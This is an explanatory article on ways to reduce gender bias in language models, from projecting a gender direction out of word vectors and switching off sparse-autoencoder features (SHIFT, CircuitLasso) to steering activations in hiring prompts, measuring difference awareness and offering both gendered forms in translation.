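IRM doesn't require the developer to name the feature either, but it only discourages links that vary in strength between environments. If encyclopedias, newspapers and forums all linked early dates to "he" equally strongly, IRM wouldn't penalize the link. It also wouldn't penalize a masculine default that was equally strong in every environment.

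Developers can use dropout without knowing about gender or the linked feature, so in principle it could weaken correlations that nobody has thought of. But its effects were inconsistent. In the larger ALBERT model, adding dropout reduced the pronoun correlation from 0.50 to 0.21 but raised the number of words linked to first names from 3.1 to 3.9 per template. In BERT, that number fell sharply. A developer would have to test for a particular correlation to know whether dropout had weakened or strengthened it.

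## Editing a trained model and offering both genders

Changing the training data or the loss function means training again, which is expensive for a large model. Developers can instead edit the internal numbers of a trained model, or leave the model unchanged and change what the system does when someone's gender is unclear from the text.

### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

The earliest edits were to word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to that between "king" and "queen", but also to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They compared the differences for ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found a single direction, g, that accounted for most of what the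 pairs had in common.

If a word's vector w has length 1, then w·g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. The edit subtracts that part and restores the length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) ÷ ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to neutral words but not to words such as "mother" and "queen". They used dictionary definitions to help choose 218 exempt words, then extended the list to 6,449 with a classifier. They also made both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to neutral words such as "babysit".

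Ten people then rated each of 150 analogies that a program had generated from "she" and "he". At least half of the raters saw a stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies before the edit and in 6 per cent after it. The original vectors completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to..." with "nurse", and the edited ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

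*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender information had survived elsewhere in the vectors. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first of which is the gender component, and the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "nurse", (0.5, 0.87) for "receptionist" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "captain". After the edit they are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The gender components are now all zero, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

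Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy.

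These were the most extreme words in the vocabulary, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. For a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original lean and its number of masculine neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Some of that grouping is legitimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean masculine but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. A program that sorts CVs could still use any remaining pattern, much as a classifier without pronouns can use "husband".

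### SHIFT: a person decides what to switch off

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects what a classifier relies on and removes what is irrelevant. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Because so few are active at once, people can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

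The test uses *Bias in Bios* in its hardest form. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the labels give a classifier no way to tell whether its task is to recognise professions or genders. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, here the small open model Pythia-70M, as it reads these biographies.
2. Find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. In this case there were 67.
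3. Inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
4. Set those features to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with the features still switched off.

Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the share of answers that matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that did not use gender would score about 50 per cent on this measure.

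| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

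The original classifier mostly recognised gender. SHIFT nearly removed that dependence, and with retraining the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also made the classifier more accurate for the worst-performing group than choosing the same number with the help of gender labels. Switching off individual neurons worked much less well, and people could interpret hardly any of the neurons.

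Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. That would be an advantage over group balancing, which requires someone to name the signal first. But the people who judged the features had built the dataset around gender themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence that an inspector would notice a link nobody suspected.

### The SHIFT score

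Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after switching off − baseline accuracy) ÷ (oracle accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is the original classifier, and the oracle is one trained directly on the intended task. With the figures from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining scores

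(88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 ÷ 31.1 = 0.86

The method therefore recovered 86 per cent of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The neurons in the table score 0.44. A score of 0 means the edit achieved nothing, and a negative score means it did harm.

Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of a person, rate how closely each feature related to gender and to profession. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human labels was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude often missed real connections. A faster version doesn't use Claude and instead switches off the features that contribute most to predicting gender. The two versions rank autoencoders similarly (correlation 0.81), but the faster one needs gender labels, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage.

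The score uses average accuracy, which can hide that the classifier still performs poorly on one group. In the table, two methods have the same profession accuracy and therefore the same score, although their results for the worst group differ by 13 points.

### Results since 2024

An autoencoder can only remove what it has learned to represent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained their autoencoder further on text that resembled five sample biographies, which raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by 12.5 per cent.

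Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders, each trained on what the earlier ones had failed to capture. The combination beat a single large autoencoder on all four pairs of professions they tested, but the scores were tiny. The best score was 0.066, for professors and nurses, while the best for architects and journalists was 0.013. With the baseline and oracle from the worked example, a score of 0.066 would amount to two percentage points of accuracy.

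These scores are far below 0.86 even though the language model is the same. Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features, chosen by a program, from a single layer, whereas Marks and colleagues removed 55 that they had inspected themselves, from many parts of the model. When several features carry the same information about gender and only a few are removed, the classifier can still use the rest. A SHIFT score therefore depends as much on where and how much one edits as on whether the model has separate features for gender.

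SHIFT is also slow, because it estimates the effect of each feature by running the model forwards and backwards. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper way to find the circuit, meaning the set of connected features that produces a behaviour. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features once and fits a regression that predicts the answer y from the features z by minimising

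prediction error(y, a·z) + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient aᵢ, so most become zero and the rest identify the features that matter. A person then picks out the features related to gender, as in SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, the method took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, excluding human inspection.

Yin and colleagues also tested both methods on models much larger than Pythia-70M. Each cell gives accuracy on professions, then accuracy for the worst group.

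| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Simple classifier on a few features | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

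On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT scored only 3.2 ÷ 25.5 = 0.13 when features were switched off without retraining. The classifier's answers matched gender just 51.6 per cent of the time, so gender was no longer the problem. One explanation that fits the figures is that removing the features pushed everyone's result towards the same profession, leaving the old cut-off in the wrong place. Retraining corrected this and raised the score to 0.96. Because the retraining data still links gender perfectly to profession, the classifier could have picked up any sign of gender that the inspector had missed, but it did not do so in these tests.

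CircuitLasso's clearest advantage is speed. Yin and colleagues attribute its small lead in accuracy to editing separate features rather than to a better circuit. On the larger Gemma model, the simple classifier came within two points of the best result without searching for a circuit.

### Moving hiring decisions to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks went back to directions for the hiring prompts in which warnings against bias had failed. They used short invented scenarios to find, in each layer of a model, the average activity for men and for women. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gave a direction u of length 1. They repeated this for race. When the model reads a real application, the edit changes its activity v at every word to

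v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If women's applications average 5 along the direction and men's average 3, the edit sets both to 4. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method would set them to 0, a value that might never occur in normal use. In early trials, setting the component to zero worked for two models but left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

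The midpoint edit reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to mostly below 1 point and always below 2.5. The main figures concern race, but Karvonen and Marks's gender results show similar trends, with gaps that were usually smaller to begin with. The edit also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at a candidate's race, although they had found the direction using explicit signals such as names. They did not test indirect signs of gender, such as membership of a women's society.

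The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. It requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer who rents a closed model can't apply it.

Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies here too, since removing one direction per layer may leave traces of gender. But Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions, which are what matter to a candidate. Their edit doesn't need to erase everything the model associates with gender, and they say it isn't meant to.

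### One planted correlation

In every SHIFT test, the researchers plant a single known correlation and have balanced data to check whether the edit worked. Real text contains many weaker correlations at once, and few come with balanced data. An inspector also has to make harder decisions than the tests suggest. For example, a feature that responds to "women" is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor but relevant to whether she teaches women's history.

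An inspector might well find a feature behind the link between 1953 and "he", one that responds to early dates and makes "he" more likely. But switching it off could damage the model's ability to use dates where they matter. Also, a profession classifier can still rely on the description of a person's work after gender is removed from a biography, while the 1953 sentence contains nothing better to rely on than the date.

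### When gender should make a difference

Removing gender can also cause errors. *GKnow* (2026) describes how models entangle gender bias with factual knowledge of gender, such as the link between "mother" and "she". It cites work by Zakizadeh and colleagues in which methods for reducing bias damaged that knowledge.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong. A model that ignored such differences could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

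They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four about facts and four about values. In half of each set, the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. Two scores summarise the results:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct picks, divided by the same number plus the cases in which the model singled out a group when it should have treated both the same.

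Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. A prompt against bias reduces the correct picks to 300 and the wrong ones to 50. Contextual awareness rises to 300 ÷ 350 = 0.86, and an ordinary bias test would also show an improvement, but the model now misses half of the differences it used to identify.

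Wang and colleagues tried four such prompts on three large models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation said after the prompt that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

The scores combine gender with race, religion and other categories, and the study tested prompts rather than internal edits. Still, an edit that removes gender at every word would probably cause the same problem, because the model couldn't recover the information for questions that need it. An employer could limit the damage by applying the edit only while the model screens candidates.

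Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to judge the situation and answer in one step. They had models decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering the question. Across ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompts. This is encouraging, but a model can also raise that score by singling out groups more often, whether or not it should. Zhang and colleagues used only the questions about values, where the right answer depends partly on whose values one accepts.

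### Hiding gender from the model

Instead of editing the model, an organisation can remove gender from the text. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested this on emergency triage, where five models rated how urgently patients needed care. It reports a flip rate, which reflects how often a rating changes with the patient's gender. Removing the name, age and gender greatly reduced the flip rate for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano and made no difference for DeepSeek V3.1. For Nemotron 3 Super, the rate rose from 43.8 to 63.5 per cent, and the measure of accuracy fell from 0.436 to 0.208. Age matters in medicine, so the loss of accuracy may have little to do with gender.

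Instructions to be fair were no more reliable. They raised the flip rate from 12.7 to 34.3 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano, which had improved when the patient's details were hidden.

### Showing both forms, neutral wording or a question

When the target language requires a gender, a translation service can offer both forms instead of guessing. It first has to detect that the source leaves gender open, for instance with McMilin's date test. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences leave someone's gender open and a detector is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of sentence. It would flag 270 of the open sentences and 70 of the 700 in which gender is settled. The service would still guess without warning in the other 30 open sentences, and about one in five of its warnings would be unnecessary.

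Once the service finds a sentence that leaves gender open, it can show both forms. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which has offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish "o bir doktor". The user then makes a choice that would otherwise be hidden inside the system. This works whatever caused the model's preference, whether a stereotype, a date or a masculine default.

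The number of versions doubles with each person whose gender is unspecified. The Turkish sentence about a father's will has two versions, but a text about ten such people has 1,024. For anything longer than a sentence, the service would have to offer a choice for each person and apply it wherever that person appears, which requires working out who each pronoun refers to.

In February 2025, Google Translate gave only one translation, without a choice of genders, for Savoldi and colleagues' Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse. Most translation tests record only one output per sentence, so their scores don't show how often Google Translate, DeepL or a chatbot offers users a choice in 2026.

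Neutral wording needs only one version, however many people the text mentions. In English, "they" is usually enough, though "Their father left them the house" could also mean several children inherited it. Neutral wording is harder in languages such as Italian, but a translator can often choose words that show no gender, as many of TowerInstruct's translations did. Newer neutral forms are less reliable for now, as Mewes and colleagues found with German pronouns.

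Asking is most useful when the answer applies to a whole document. In the Italian talks that Savoldi and colleagues studied, editing the text to refer to the speaker as a woman took 66 minutes longer than editing it to refer to the speaker as a man. One question about the speaker's gender could save much of that time if the system follows the answer throughout. The user also has to know the answer. People translating their own CVs do, but someone reading a foreign news report about a stranger may not, and a company that translates thousands of reviews automatically has nobody to ask.
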